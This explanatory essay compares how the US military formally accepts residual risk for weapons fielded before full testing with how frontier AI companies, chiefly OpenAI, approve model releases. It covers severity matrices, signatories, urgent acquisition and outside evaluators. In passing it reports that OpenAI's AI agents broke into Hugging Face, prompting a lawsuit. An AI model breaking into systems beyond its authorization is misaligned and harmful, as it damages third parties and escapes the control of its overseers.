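# Who accepts the remaining risk: weapons fielded before full testing and frontier AI models at release

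## What it means to accept a residual risk

Risk acceptance is the decision to go ahead with a system despite a danger its makers know about and have not removed. In the United States military, it is a formal step that requires a signature before troops handle a weapon with known hazards. The companies that build the most powerful AI models use much of the same language when they decide whether to release one.

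A commander in a war zone may need a weapon against, say, small drones and be unable to wait for years of trials. An acquisition official then reviews a list of the weapon's known faults, including some that affect safety, and approves it for shipment. *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers, summarizes a policy under which an urgent program need not resolve every known deficiency before production or deployment. The milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a program may move to its next stage, consults the user and the office that validated the request, then decides which faults the program must fix first and which risks it can accept.

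When the chief executive of an AI company decides whether to release a model, the available tests measure some dangers well, others only by proxy, and a few hardly at all. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, treats a one-time measurement of what a model can do as a lower bound on what it may do in real use. An executive who approves a release on that basis knows that the danger may be greater than the tests showed.

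A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Release means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. Internal deployment is use by the company's own staff, whether or not the model is later released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with a safety review before a model moves on, and names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that the company held back. A safety framework is a company's published rules for measuring a model's dangers and deciding on safeguards. The company can also rewrite these rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was doing so in August 2026, after a model called Astra came near the framework's critical threshold for cyberattack ability.

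The Department of Defense has also gone by the name Department of War since 2025, but the old name still appears in its rulebooks. For example, the Department of the Air Force's *Urgent Capability Acquisition*, dated December 2025, carries the heading "DoD Instruction 5000.81".

### From hazard to residual risk

*MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the Department of Defense's standard for system safety, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an accident causing death, injury, or damage to equipment or the environment. It defines risk as the combination of how bad the accident would be and how likely it is.

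In an invented example, a truck-mounted missile launcher has a safety switch that sometimes sticks, so the launcher could fire while a soldier stands behind it. The sticking switch is the hazard. Because the accident could kill, its severity is Catastrophic, the worst of four categories. Suppose the engineers judge its probability "Remote", meaning unlikely but possible in the life of one launcher. The standard's matrix then gives a risk level of Serious, the second highest of four. For a whole fleet, "Remote" means that the department can reasonably expect the accident to happen.

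A safeguard, which the standard calls a "mitigation measure", is anything that removes a hazard or lowers its risk. The Department of Defense ranks safeguards by how well they work: designing the hazard out, then design changes that make the accident rarer or milder, then devices that interrupt it, then warnings, and last signs, procedures, training and protective gear. An engineer cannot record a hazard as "Eliminated" on the basis of training. The safeguards that OpenAI lists for a released AI model include classifiers that flag misuse, automated detection and human review. Most of these would fall in the lower half of the military ranking because they leave the dangerous ability in the model.

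Residual risk is the risk that remains once all planned safeguards and fixes are in place. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D* (2000) used "residual mishap risk" in its headings, but the 2012 edition dropped the phrase. In the conference briefing *MIL-STD-882E*, Gill (2012), a consultant at Booz Allen Hamilton, traces the change to the department's policy that officials must accept a risk before anyone is exposed to it. Troops often receive a weapon before all the planned fixes have arrived, so the newer standard separates "target risk", the level the program manager plans to reach, from "event risk", the level for one version of the system at a particular test or fielding. For example, if a better switch is a year away and the first launchers ship with a warning placard, the target risk may be Medium, but the official who signs today accepts a Serious event risk.

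AI companies also speak of residual risk. As with weapons, whoever signs to accept it may be accepting either the risk as it is today or the risk expected once promised safeguards work. Any harm from early fielding or early release comes from the difference between the two.

Formal risk acceptance is a recorded decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to go ahead with a known residual risk. Nobody can accept a hazard that nobody has found. When accident reports reveal a new hazard after fielding, or show that an old one is worse than the engineers thought, the department requires a new acceptance. Gill adds that an acceptance holds only for a given configuration and given conditions of use, so a launcher that moves from a desert range to a ship's deck needs to be reassessed. Similarly, OpenAI documents why it finds a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under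 which that justification may no longer hold.

The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". OpenAI uses capability tiers and safety margins, then makes what it calls a holistic judgment on the evidence. Neither relies on a number alone. In both cases a risk becomes acceptable because someone with the authority to accept it did so, and a reader who wants to know whether a danger was tolerable has to start by finding out who accepted it.

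### Four roles that people confuse

Assessing a risk, advising on it, accepting it and bearing it are separate roles, but people often blur them when they say a system "got approval".

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) requires a weapons program's lead systems engineer, who works for the program manager, to analyze the hazards and assess the risks. Specialists and safety review boards advise. An official accepts the remaining risk, though the soldier standing behind the launcher bears it. The more serious the risk, the more senior the official must be.

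At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, both assesses residual risk and recommends whether a model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. "OpenAI Leadership" decides whether to accept the risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, it can approve or reject the group's recommendations, with oversight from a committee of the board. Many people who have never used the product also bear the risk, because they could be harmed in the kinds of incidents that OpenAI's governance framework counts as severe, such as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

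The most common mistake is to treat the adviser as the person who accepted the risk. "The safety team cleared it" may be true, but it doesn't identify who decided. A second mistake is to say that soldiers accept the risk when they climb into the vehicle. They may not know of the hazard, and they have no authority to accept it on the record. They do, however, take on part of the work of reducing it. DAU notes that in the urgent process, accepted risks allow users to develop tactics and procedures that reduce the operational danger.

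Civilians bear some of the risk as well. The 2012 standard already told engineers to consider the public when they look for hazards, and DeLuca, in a briefing on the standard's future, describes a September 2023 change that added civilian harm mitigation. But the user representative, who speaks for the troops when officials accept a risk, is by definition a military command or agency, and the definition provides no equivalent representative for civilians.

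### Certification, waivers and liability

Acceptance is also often confused with certification, waivers and legal liability. Certification is a finding that a thing meets a set standard. An Air Force airworthiness authority can certify an aircraft's design while the program's own chain of command still decides whether to accept each hazard. A waiver excuses someone from a rule. Congress gave the Secretary of Defense a power called Rapid Acquisition Authority, which DAU recommends where a waiver would greatly speed delivery. The Secretary might use it to set aside a contracting regulation for a weapon, but the weapon's hazards would stay the same. Legal liability is an obligation that a court can impose whether or not anybody signed anything. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, for example, that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's AI agents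 broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

Accountability overlaps with liability but is broader. An accountable person or body is identifiable, must answer for a decision, and can suffer consequences for it, such as a court judgment or the loss of a command or job.

### What "untested" means

A weapon that newspapers call "untested" has usually been tested many times, but not yet under realistic combat conditions. The contractor and the program office will have fired it on a range, with engineers standing by, to see whether it meets its specification. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon as they would in war, against an opponent who tries to defeat it. Live-fire testing uses real munitions to find out how well the system survives hits or how much damage it does. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently oversees realistic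 testing.

Even an urgent program must assess performance, safety and survivability, among other things. According to DAU, it may also require "a rapid and focused operational assessment" and, where applicable, live-fire testing before deployment. But a few weeks may not allow much realistic testing. A short assessment can catch a launcher that fires by itself on the first day, but it is much less likely to show what happens after three months of dust or after the enemy has worked out how to fool the sensor.

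AI models are also released before their dangers have been fully tested. OpenAI describes its pre-release evaluations as proxies for danger and checks them with expert attackers and outside evaluations. For harmful manipulation, such as running influence campaigns, it thinks that monitoring after release may work better than evaluation before it. It also says that nobody can fully study a model's help with nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. And people keep finding better prompts and better surrounding software, so a model may become able to do more without itself changing. A company can give a smaller group access first, but it can't rehearse a general release as closely as Pentagon testers, given enough time and money, can rehearse a battle.

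### Five tests for any arrangement

Five questions about who owns a decision allow a comparison between organizations as different as an Army program office and an AI company. A reckless decision could pass all five, because they don't test whether the decision is sound.

1. Do the rules name a person or an office? An office is enough, provided that others can find out who held it on the day. "Component acquisition executive", the top acquisition official of a military department or defense agency, passes easily. "Leadership" passes only if the company has written down whom the word covers.

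2. Does the level of the signature rise with the severity of the risk? The program manager answers to superiors for cost, schedule and performance, and so has reasons of their own to tolerate a hazard that would take a year to fix. Sending the gravest risks to someone further from the schedule works against that. It has a price, since the senior official usually knows less about the machine.

3. Do the people exposed have a say? There are degrees here. In ordinary programs the user representative must give formal concurrence before officials accept a serious or high risk, and must be a peer of the official who accepts it. In urgent programs, DAU speaks of consultation, which is weaker. Gill calls concurrence a recommendation, by which she means that the official may still refuse a risk that the users were ready to take. That leaves the harder case, where the users say no and the official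 wants to go ahead.

4. Is there a written record that others can read? Much depends on who the others are. The military standard requires a running log of hazards, safeguards and acceptances that both the contractor and the government can open. When the Pentagon commissions an independent technical risk assessment of a program, the organizations responsible must keep the underlying analysis for congressional committees, as the Department of Defense lays down. OpenAI promises to publish its findings with each frontier release. It would also like to have "safety cases", structured arguments from evidence of the kind that other safety-critical industries use, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

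5. Can someone outside the project stop the decision or impose a consequence? A veto works before the harm and a lawsuit after it, and an arrangement may have one without the other. Access alone gives neither. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms that one of them, Apollo Research, announced. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Those terms help with the fourth question. On the fifth they give an outsider a way to embarrass the company, which may count for something, but a right to publish is not a power to halt a release.

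## Signatures graded by severity in ordinary weapons programs

In an ordinary weapons program, the rank of the person who must sign for a risk depends on the size of the risk. Engineers grade the risk with the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard known as MIL-STD-882E. A separate acquisition policy matches each grade to an official. The rules on who signs are strict, but the grading is fairly loose, which causes most of the arrangement's problems.

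### From severity and probability to a risk level

Engineers first assess how bad an accident could be. The standard has four severity categories, and an accident belongs in a category if it meets any one of that category's criteria.

| Severity | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
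| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible but significant | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs a working day or more | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The highest severity category, Catastrophic, starts at one death, so it includes both a hazard that could kill one mechanic and a hazard that could kill a battalion.

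Next the engineers estimate how likely the accident is. Each level has a description in words and, in an appendix, a numerical range.

| Probability | In the life of one item | Numerical range |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Likely to happen often | 1 in 10 or more |
| Probable (B) | Will happen several times | From 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10 |
| Occasional (C) | Likely to happen at some time | From 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100 |
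| Remote (D) | Unlikely, but possible | From 1 in 1,000,000 to just under 1 in 1,000 |
| Improbable (E) | So unlikely that engineers may assume it won't happen | Under 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Eliminated (F) | Cannot happen | None |

The department offers the numbers as guidance only. A program can use other figures if it documents them, and it can adapt the categories or the matrix if its service formally approves. The numbers also match the verbal descriptions poorly, since an accident that will happen several times in the life of one launcher can hardly have a probability below one in ten over that life. They make more sense as rates per firing, per flight hour or per year, all of which the appendix allows.

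The matrix then combines the two judgments into a risk level.

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that could kill someone is graded at least Medium unless the engineers eliminate it. The most important threshold for these hazards is a probability of one in a thousand, where the grade changes from High to Serious. The Remote level, just below that threshold, is so wide that a one-in-two-thousand chance of a death gets the same grade as a one-in-a-million chance.

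### One hazard before and after a fix

Suppose that a hydraulic arm raises the truck-mounted launcher's heavy missile rack for firing. If a seal in the arm fails, the rack drops and could kill a soldier underneath. Records from similar cranes suggest that a seal fails once in 5,000 raisings, and the engineers estimate that somebody is under the rack one time in ten. The chance of a fatal drop is therefore one in 50,000 per raising. A crew will raise the rack about 1,000 times in the launcher's life, so the chance of a death over that life is about 2 percent.

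Under the appendix's numbers, a 2 percent probability counts as Probable. A hazard that is both Catastrophic and Probable is rated High risk, so the component acquisition executive (CAE) has to accept the risk before any crew trains on the launcher.

The contractor then adds a steel latch that catches a falling rack 99 times in 100. The chance of a death falls to about 2 in 10,000, which counts as Remote, so the risk becomes Serious and an official at the level of the program executive officer (PEO) can now sign. Lowering the risk to the program manager's level through probability alone would mean making the accident another 200 times rarer. It may be easier to make the accident less severe. If a redesigned frame stopped the rack after a few inches, so that the worst result was a crushed hand, the severity would be Critical, the risk would be Medium, and the program manager could sign.

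The department tells programs to avoid relying on signs, training and protective gear alone when an accident could be Catastrophic or Critical. Those measures include painting a warning on the arm and training crews to stand clear, which would be cheaper.

A program can also lower the level of signature it needs without changing the launcher, by counting the risk per raising instead of per lifetime. The original figure of one in 50,000 is then already Remote and the risk already Serious, so the decision does not go to the CAE. The matrix allows this, but the program has to record which definition it used, so a later reader could discover the choice.

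### Who signs at each level

The standard defers to Department of Defense policy on which officials accept risk. The 2012 text cites Instruction 5000.02, but the list of officials is now in Instruction 5000.88, *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020). The Component Acquisition Executive, or the department-wide Defense Acquisition Executive, accepts High risks. An official at the program executive officer level accepts Serious risks, and the program manager accepts Medium and Low ones. The lead systems engineer must document the acceptance before the program exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. In a joint program, officials from the lead service accept the risks.

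A program manager who cannot sign for a High risk still has considerable influence on the decision. *A Hallmark of Mission Resilience* (Asiello, 2023), a Pentagon briefing, summarizes the rule then in 5000.02, under which the program manager consults the user representative and determines which risks the program must reduce and which it can accept. By the time the CAE reads the request, the program manager has already decided that the risk is worth asking the CAE to accept.

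High and Serious risks also need the user representative's formal concurrence. Forbes (2015), in *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems*, an Air Force headquarters briefing on environment, safety and occupational health, explains that operators and maintainers will face the hazard and the acquisition officials will not, so the users need a way to prevent an acceptance they find intolerable. The acquisition official may also refuse after the users have agreed, so either side can block an acceptance.

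Forbes explains that the two sides must be of equal rank, general to general or general to senior civilian executive, so a program cannot get concurrence from someone junior. For Medium and Low risks, the user representative stays involved but has no formal say. The program manager can therefore accept a deadly hazard without another signature if the engineers grade it as Improbable.

All of this covers hazards from the system itself. Forbes adds that operational commanders can accept operational risks, the dangers of a mission, without asking the acquisition side.

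### Accepting the same hazard again

Because a risk acceptance covers only one configuration and one set of conditions, a weapon can need many, including separate ones for a first trial, a demonstration and delivery to troops. Forbes's list of such events includes air shows. Gill notes that a test can create hazards that exist nowhere else, which the program manager has to deal with as part of the safety release for the test. For a test or demonstration, the user representative is the command responsible for the people exposed during the event, which may not be the command that will eventually own the weapon.

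Policy requires a new acceptance when evidence from the field shows a worse risk, and this case is harder. For a fleet already in service, Forbes calls it an "impossible situation", because the CAE must either sign at once or let the whole fleet stop. Gill had raised the same problem three years earlier and wrote that users generally find grounding a fleet unacceptable. She wanted the signatories to insist on a deadline for the fix and on immediate warnings and training.

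The Air Force responded with a new policy in September 2015. A program manager who finds a High risk that nobody has accepted must notify the CAE and the lead command's commander, who acts as user representative, within 24 hours. The notice starts an interim acceptance, which lasts as long as the program manager specifies, typically several days, unless either recipient objects. The program manager must then request a longer acceptance, with a plan and schedule for repairs. If the risk can't be reduced further, the last extension can run for the rest of the system's life.

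This is a reasonable way to avoid grounding a fleet by default, but for a few days it leaves unclear who owns the risk, just when that matters most. A program manager's notice, with no objection from two people, is enough to keep the fleet operating under a risk that only the CAE can accept. If an aircraft crashed on the third day, the record would show that the CAE had failed to object, which is a weaker form of decision than a signature.

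Forbes also explains that nobody in the acquisition chain can ground an aircraft. The program manager can recommend grounding, and the CAE has 24 hours to say whether to support it. If the CAE refuses to accept the risk, or the user representative refuses to concur, the decision passes to the commanders who operate the aircraft. Each commander either grounds their own part of the fleet or accepts the High risk and keeps flying. The user representative's refusal therefore blocks the CAE's signature but does not by itself ground the aircraft.

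### Missing software tests count as a risk

The Department of Defense acknowledges that rating risk by severity and probability does not work for software. The probability that a software function will fail is hard to determine, and engineers cannot take it from historical data because software is mostly specific to its use. The standard therefore has them leave out probability and assess severity together with how much control the software has over dangerous hardware.

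Software falls into five categories of control. Autonomous software, the highest category, can cause an accident without any chance for a person or device to detect the problem and step in. Semi-autonomous software leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to act. Software in the third category issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with redundant protection against each hazard. Software in the fourth only informs an operator's decisions, and software in the fifth has no bearing on safety.

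The category and the severity together give a criticality index from 1 to 5. If the launcher's software could fire at a drone with no time for anyone to intervene, the index would be 1, because a mistake could kill someone. If a soldier had to complete the firing command and independent safeguards were in place, the index would be 2. The index determines how much analysis and testing the program must do, and the standard assigns a risk level to any of that work the program leaves out. The last column of the table below gives the signatory for each risk level under 5000.88.

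| Criticality index | Required work | Risk level if the work is unspecified or incomplete | Who must accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing | High | CAE |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety testing | Serious | PEO level |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing | Medium | Program manager |
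| 4 | Safety testing | Low | Program manager |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have judged that the software does not affect safety | Not a safety matter | Nobody |

When work is missing at index 1, the program manager must either spend the money to do it or prepare a formal assessment so that someone of the right rank can accept a High risk. The program manager must document the choice either way. The missing work is treated as a risk even if no engineer has shown that the software is likely to fail.

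An optional appendix offers another substitute for probability, the number of independent safeguards that would remain after a software defect. If none would remain to prevent a death or severe injury, the risk is High. With one safeguard it is Serious, with two it is Medium, and with three it is Low. Engineers can usually count the safeguards in a design long before they can estimate a failure rate.

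This part of the standard is the most relevant to AI. The behavior of a large AI model comes mainly from numbers set in training rather than written by programmers, so analyzing its code reveals little about what it will do. A weapons program that gave such a model autonomous control of a launcher would struggle to complete the work required for index 1. On a plain reading of the rule, it would then need the CAE's signature on a High risk, however well the model had performed in trials. A model that only advised an operator could be placed at index 3, where incomplete work counts as a Medium risk and only the program manager has to sign. Who must sign therefore depends largely on whether the engineers believe the operator will actually check the advice.

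An AI company could adopt the same rule for its releases. If it had not finished evaluating whether a model helps people make biological weapons, it would have to treat the model as if it does, and someone senior would have to accept that risk.

### Portfolio executives and the 2026 rules

The middle level of risk acceptance has a new title, portfolio acquisition executive (PAE). On November 7, 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth unveiled a memorandum that made "speed to capability" the guiding principle of defense acquisition, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). He also announced that PAEs would replace the program executive offices. Authority would run directly from the program manager to the PAE, the "single accountable official" (quoted in Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives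 these executives power to move money and quickly adjust a system's features to deliver on time and under budget.

The Air Force converted five portfolios in January 2026 and the rest by July 4. According to *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), a notice from AFACPO, the office that maintains the service's guide to acquisition procedure, the guide will treat PEO and PAE as synonyms until the underlying policy changes. Serious risks in the Air Force therefore now go to the PAE instead of the PEO, while High risks still go to the CAE.

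According to the same notice, the Air Force has also delegated milestone decision authority to the PAEs, except for certain special-interest programs, the largest programs under Pentagon oversight, and some critical weapon systems with their own manager. In most programs, the same person is now responsible for the speed of delivery, decides whether the weapon moves into production, and accepts its Serious risks, while someone outside the portfolio still accepts the High risks.

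The executives' rank is a smaller worry. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation, redesignates executives as PAEs* names the holders of all 17 posts, and five of them are colonels, one acting. If the services apply the equal-standing rule literally, another colonel may speak for the users when one of these colonels accepts a Serious risk, whereas Forbes had generals and senior civilians in mind.

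The standard has not changed in 2026. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalog entry, lists the amended edition of September 2023 as active and most current. A May 2026 safety supplement, the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still cites MIL-STD-882E. DeLuca reported in October 2024 that a Pentagon working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard and could recommend revising it, canceling it or replacing it with a civilian standard. A revision would come out in increments, starting with an edition called 882F.

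Policy has changed more. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records a change to 5000.02 on April 8, 2026, which AFACPO's *New DoWI 5000.02 incorporated into Modernization Process Model v26.04.17* (2026) announced without mentioning safety risks. The log shows no change since 2020 to 5000.88, which grades the signatures by severity. It also records that in January 2026 the department replaced JCIDS, its process for setting military requirements. AFACPO describes the replacement as a process focused on joint operational problems and the needs of combatant commands. The standard still defines the user representative at fielding, which speaks for the soldiers, as the command designated by JCIDS, so the definition will rely on an abolished process until someone updates it.

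### How the ladder does on the five tests

The system clearly names an office for each risk level, and in the Air Force anyone can look up who holds the middle one. Getting from the standard to the right instruction takes some patience.

It also meets the severity criterion because more senior people accept graver risks, though the PAE's double role qualifies this. Program managers still accept the risks in 11 of the matrix's 20 boxes, those rated Medium or Low.

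The people exposed have a real say, but only troops have it, and only over High and Serious risks.

The government must keep the system configuration and the documents behind each risk acceptance for the life of the system, so an investigator can determine decades later who accepted which risk and on what evidence. These records are mostly internal, and the standard does not give the public access to them.

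Outside control is the weakest part of this system. The Department of Defense requires independent review teams, and the CAE approves their members to keep out anyone under the program office's influence. The teams report critical problems directly to the CAE, and the program manager must correct them to the CAE's satisfaction. Safety review boards also give advice. But the CAE is a senior official of the service that wants the weapon, and everyone who signs to accept risk works in the department. If an acceptance turns out badly, the signature identifies who must answer for it, but superiors, Congress or a court must hold that person to account.

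### The missing probabilities

All of these answers assume that the engineers classified the hazard's risk correctly. To do that, they have to estimate its probability, which they cannot do for a weapon that has hardly been tested.

If an accident has probability *p* on each trial, the chance of getting through *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*) raised to the power *n*. To be 95 percent confident that *p* is below some limit, engineers need enough accident-free trials that a system at the limit would have only a 5 percent chance of matching the result. That number is about 3 divided by the limit. Showing that a deadly accident is rarer than one in a thousand, the line between High and Serious, takes about 3,000 trials without an accident. Showing that it is rarer than one in a million, so that the program manager may sign, takes about 3 million.

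Suppose a program has raised the launcher's rack 50 times without a drop. That result rules out only probabilities above about 6 percent, with the same confidence. The true figure could be anywhere from Probable to Improbable, so the test data don't show whether the CAE, the PAE or the program manager should sign.

Engineers have other evidence. Under the standard, they should learn from similar systems and, where they have no good numbers, rely on the verbal descriptions. This works tolerably for a hydraulic seal, because the technology is old and crane records may give a decent estimate, but much less well for a new sensor or a new kind of warhead. There, a rating of "Remote" may be little more than the opinion of an engineer who works for the program manager. Urgent fielding makes the problem worse because it shortens the trials that might have corrected the rating. Corrections then come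 from use in the field, where the first good evidence may be a soldier's injury.

The software rule offers a solution because it requires a program that lacks evidence to get a signature from a higher official. The department could apply the same default to hardware by counting any hazard that could kill as High until the relevant tests were done. The standard has no such default for hardware, and adding one would send many more decisions to the CAE, including a good number about seals and latches that the program manager understands better.

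## Acceptance when a commander cannot wait

Engineers in an ordinary program may have years to gather the evidence that determines who accepts the risk of a hazard, but a commander whose troops are under attack may be able to wait only weeks. For such cases, the Department of Defense has a separate process with less testing and paperwork, in which the milestone decision authority (MDA) makes the main decisions.

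The urgent acquisition route follows DoD Instruction 5000.81, in force since December 31, 2019. The Department of the Air Force reprints the instruction word for word with its own additions in bold, and DAU lists no update to the joint text since 2019. The instruction covers equipment that a program can field in under two years, for at most $525 million in development and testing or $3.065 billion in production, in 2020 dollars.

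### From request to validated need

Suppose small drones are killing soldiers at bases in the Middle East, and the truck-mounted launcher from the earlier sections could shoot them down. The combatant commander, who commands US forces in the region, ranks the need against others and submits it to the Joint Staff. Under the Department of Defense's *Rapid Fulfillment of Combatant Commander Urgent Operational Needs* (2022), the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff validates it. The Chairman should consider how leaving the need unmet would affect the mission and the safety of US forces.

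A validated request therefore shows that waiting is dangerous, but it can't show that the launcher is safe because nobody has formally chosen one yet.

Each service handles needs that belong to it alone. In the Air Force, the deputy chief of staff for requirements validates them. The joint procedure is currently somewhat inconsistent. Instruction 5000.81 still sends joint requests through JCIDS, which has been abolished, and DAU lists the old urgent procedure alongside the charter of the new process.

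### Who decides which faults may stay

The Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, a Pentagon office that tracks urgent requests, assigns a validated joint need to a military department or agency. The component acquisition executive (CAE) there must immediately appoint a program manager and a milestone decision authority (MDA). The program manager compares possible weapons and documents the safety risks of each. The comparison must include the risk to the requesting commander if nothing effective arrives on time.

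The MDA approves the chosen solution, how many to build and how to test it. A short plan listing the tests, schedule and equipment can generally replace a full test and evaluation master plan.

| Step | Who decides | What the requesting commander or the users do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The combatant commander | Identify the need and rank it |
| Validation | The Chairman, or the service for its own needs | Make the case |
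| Appointments | The CAE | Nothing |
| Choice of weapon | The MDA | Help to set the minimum performance |
| Faults and risks to leave | The MDA | Give a view |
| Production and fielding | The MDA, with DOT&E's concurrence on programs it oversees | Coordinate the fielding |
| Assessment in the field | The program manager, through a test organization if practical | Report how the weapon performs and whether it meets the need |
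| Disposition | The head of the department or agency | Give a view on disposal |

The fifth row is the important one. The commander asks for the weapon, but the MDA consults the users and the office that validated the need, then determines "which deficiencies must be resolved and what risks can be accepted".

Suppose the steel latch for the launcher's rack is three months away, and the MDA ships 40 launchers without it. Each crew raises its rack twice a day, for a total of 7,200 raisings before the latches arrive. At the earlier estimate of one fatal drop in 50,000 raisings, the chance that a rack kills somebody in those three months is about 13 percent. If the commander expects drones to kill several soldiers over the same period, and the launcher would stop even half of the attacks, shipping it without the latch is the better choice. But this assumes the launcher works, which the shortened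 tests also leave uncertain.

There is a fair case for letting the commander make this tradeoff, because the commander's troops bear both dangers and the commander knows more about the drones than anyone in an acquisition office. But a commander who has asked for a weapon is already inclined to take it and has probably never seen the engineering data. The launcher may also stay in the Army long after that commander has moved on. The MDA knows the launcher better but is hardly neutral, because the MDA's job is to deliver it quickly.

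Operational commanders decide how their troops work, so they can informally reject the launchers by leaving them in their crates. But they can't make the MDA ship a weapon or pay for a fix. An urgent need doesn't guarantee approval from safety boards either, as Marines in Iraq found when they asked for laser dazzlers.

It is unclear how this rule fits with the ordinary signature requirements. In an ordinary program, the launcher without its latch would be a High risk, so the CAE would have to sign and the users would have to concur. Instruction 5000.81 has no severity grades and requires only consultation, but it doesn't repeal the ordinary requirements. A careful program would get both the MDA's decision and a signature of the right rank for each hazard, but a hurried one could read the phrase about what risks can be accepted as giving the MDA the whole decision, and the plain wording would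 support that reading.

The Department of Defense's directive on urgent needs tells its components to favor speed and "accept reasonable risk" on cost, performance, training and several other matters, but safety is not on the list.

### After the weapon arrives

The program must give the troops technical data that includes the known hazards and the accepted accident risks. The launcher's crews should therefore learn that the rack can fall, whereas many people exposed to a residual risk are never told about it. The crews can then stay out from under the rack, though the department ranks this kind of safeguard as the weakest.

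After deployment, the program manager has an operational test organization assess the weapon in the field, if practical. If not, the program manager can assess feedback from users instead, which means evaluating their own program's weapon based on what the troops have time to write down.

Even so, the program can learn much more from field use than from the fifty test raisings, which left the launcher's rating anywhere from Probable to Improbable. At the estimated rate of one seal failure in 5,000 raisings, the 7,200 raisings of the first three months have about a 76 percent chance of producing at least one falling rack. Most falling racks would hit nobody, so the program can probably learn about the fault without an injury if crews report these near misses.

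Within a year of the weapon's entry into service, the department or agency must appoint an official to analyze what should happen to it. The official considers performance and accident data, among other things, and recommends disposal, continued use for the current operation, or conversion into a regular program. The head of the department or agency then has four months to record a decision. If the appointment came at twelve months and the analysis took six, the launcher could be in use for 22 months before anybody had to decide its future.

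Continued use can be renewed indefinitely, but somebody has to make and document the decision again at least every two years. This rule is useful because a risk that an official accepted in an emergency otherwise tends to go unreviewed and become permanent.

### The testing office's veto and its staff

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the strongest check on the MDA. No one else outside the service that wants the weapon has comparable power to withhold agreement during an urgent program. For a program under DOT&E's oversight, the MDA needs the director to agree that the weapon has been adequately reviewed, performs satisfactorily and is ready for production and deployment. The director also approves the test plans and the plan for assessing the weapon after deployment, and reports to Congress.

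The power covers only readiness, and the rule that determines which safety faults may remain does not require DOT&E's concurrence. The power also applies only to programs the director selects. DOT&E monitors all urgent programs, but the services approve the test plans for those the director does not select.

In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found that the office was doing redundant work the law did not require.

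The order left the director's formal powers alone. The instruction still requires concurrence, and a director with 46 people can refuse it just as a director with 94 could. But a smaller staff makes it harder to know when to refuse. Someone has to read each test plan, visit the range and check the service's account of the results, and urgent programs need those people at short notice. The director can oversee fewer programs, which removes the veto over the ones dropped from the list, or review the same number less thoroughly. Outsiders would find less thorough reviews much harder to spot than a shorter list, because the concurrence would look the same on paper.

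Hegseth's argument would be stronger if the services' own test organizations could fill the gap. They already do much of the testing and know the equipment. But they belong to the services that are buying it, and Congress created DOT&E because it wanted someone independent of those services.

### Delegation without a letter

Instruction 5000.81 also allows the department to delegate approval "to a level that promotes expeditious fielding of capabilities". Decisions ordinarily go to more senior officials as the danger grows, but this clause lets more junior officials decide when speed matters. The two rules can conflict when a weapon is both dangerous and urgently needed.

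Under the Air Force supplement of December 2025, the service's top acquisition official keeps the decision for the largest programs. For smaller ones, the program executive officer can make the decision or delegate it to "any authorized individual", who cannot delegate it further. Most urgent programs will fall into this smaller group, because the cost ceilings for the urgent route match the thresholds at which the department classes a program as major.

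Delegations must be in writing, but the top acquisition official can waive that requirement. The waiver provision may predate the supplement, because the supplement's summary of changes lists only the addition of the Space Force, organizational updates and grammar corrections.

Waiving the delegation letter saves very little time, since the letter can be one paragraph long. The MDA must still record each decision in a memorandum, so an investigator would normally find a name, but might not find proof that the named person had the authority to decide. If a rack fell on someone, the executive could say that the delegation never covered safety faults, the subordinate could say that it did, and no document would settle the dispute. The official who waived the letter would then be the right person to question, but the supplement doesn't require anyone to record the waiver, so the investigator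 might not be able to identify that official.

### Rapid acquisition authority

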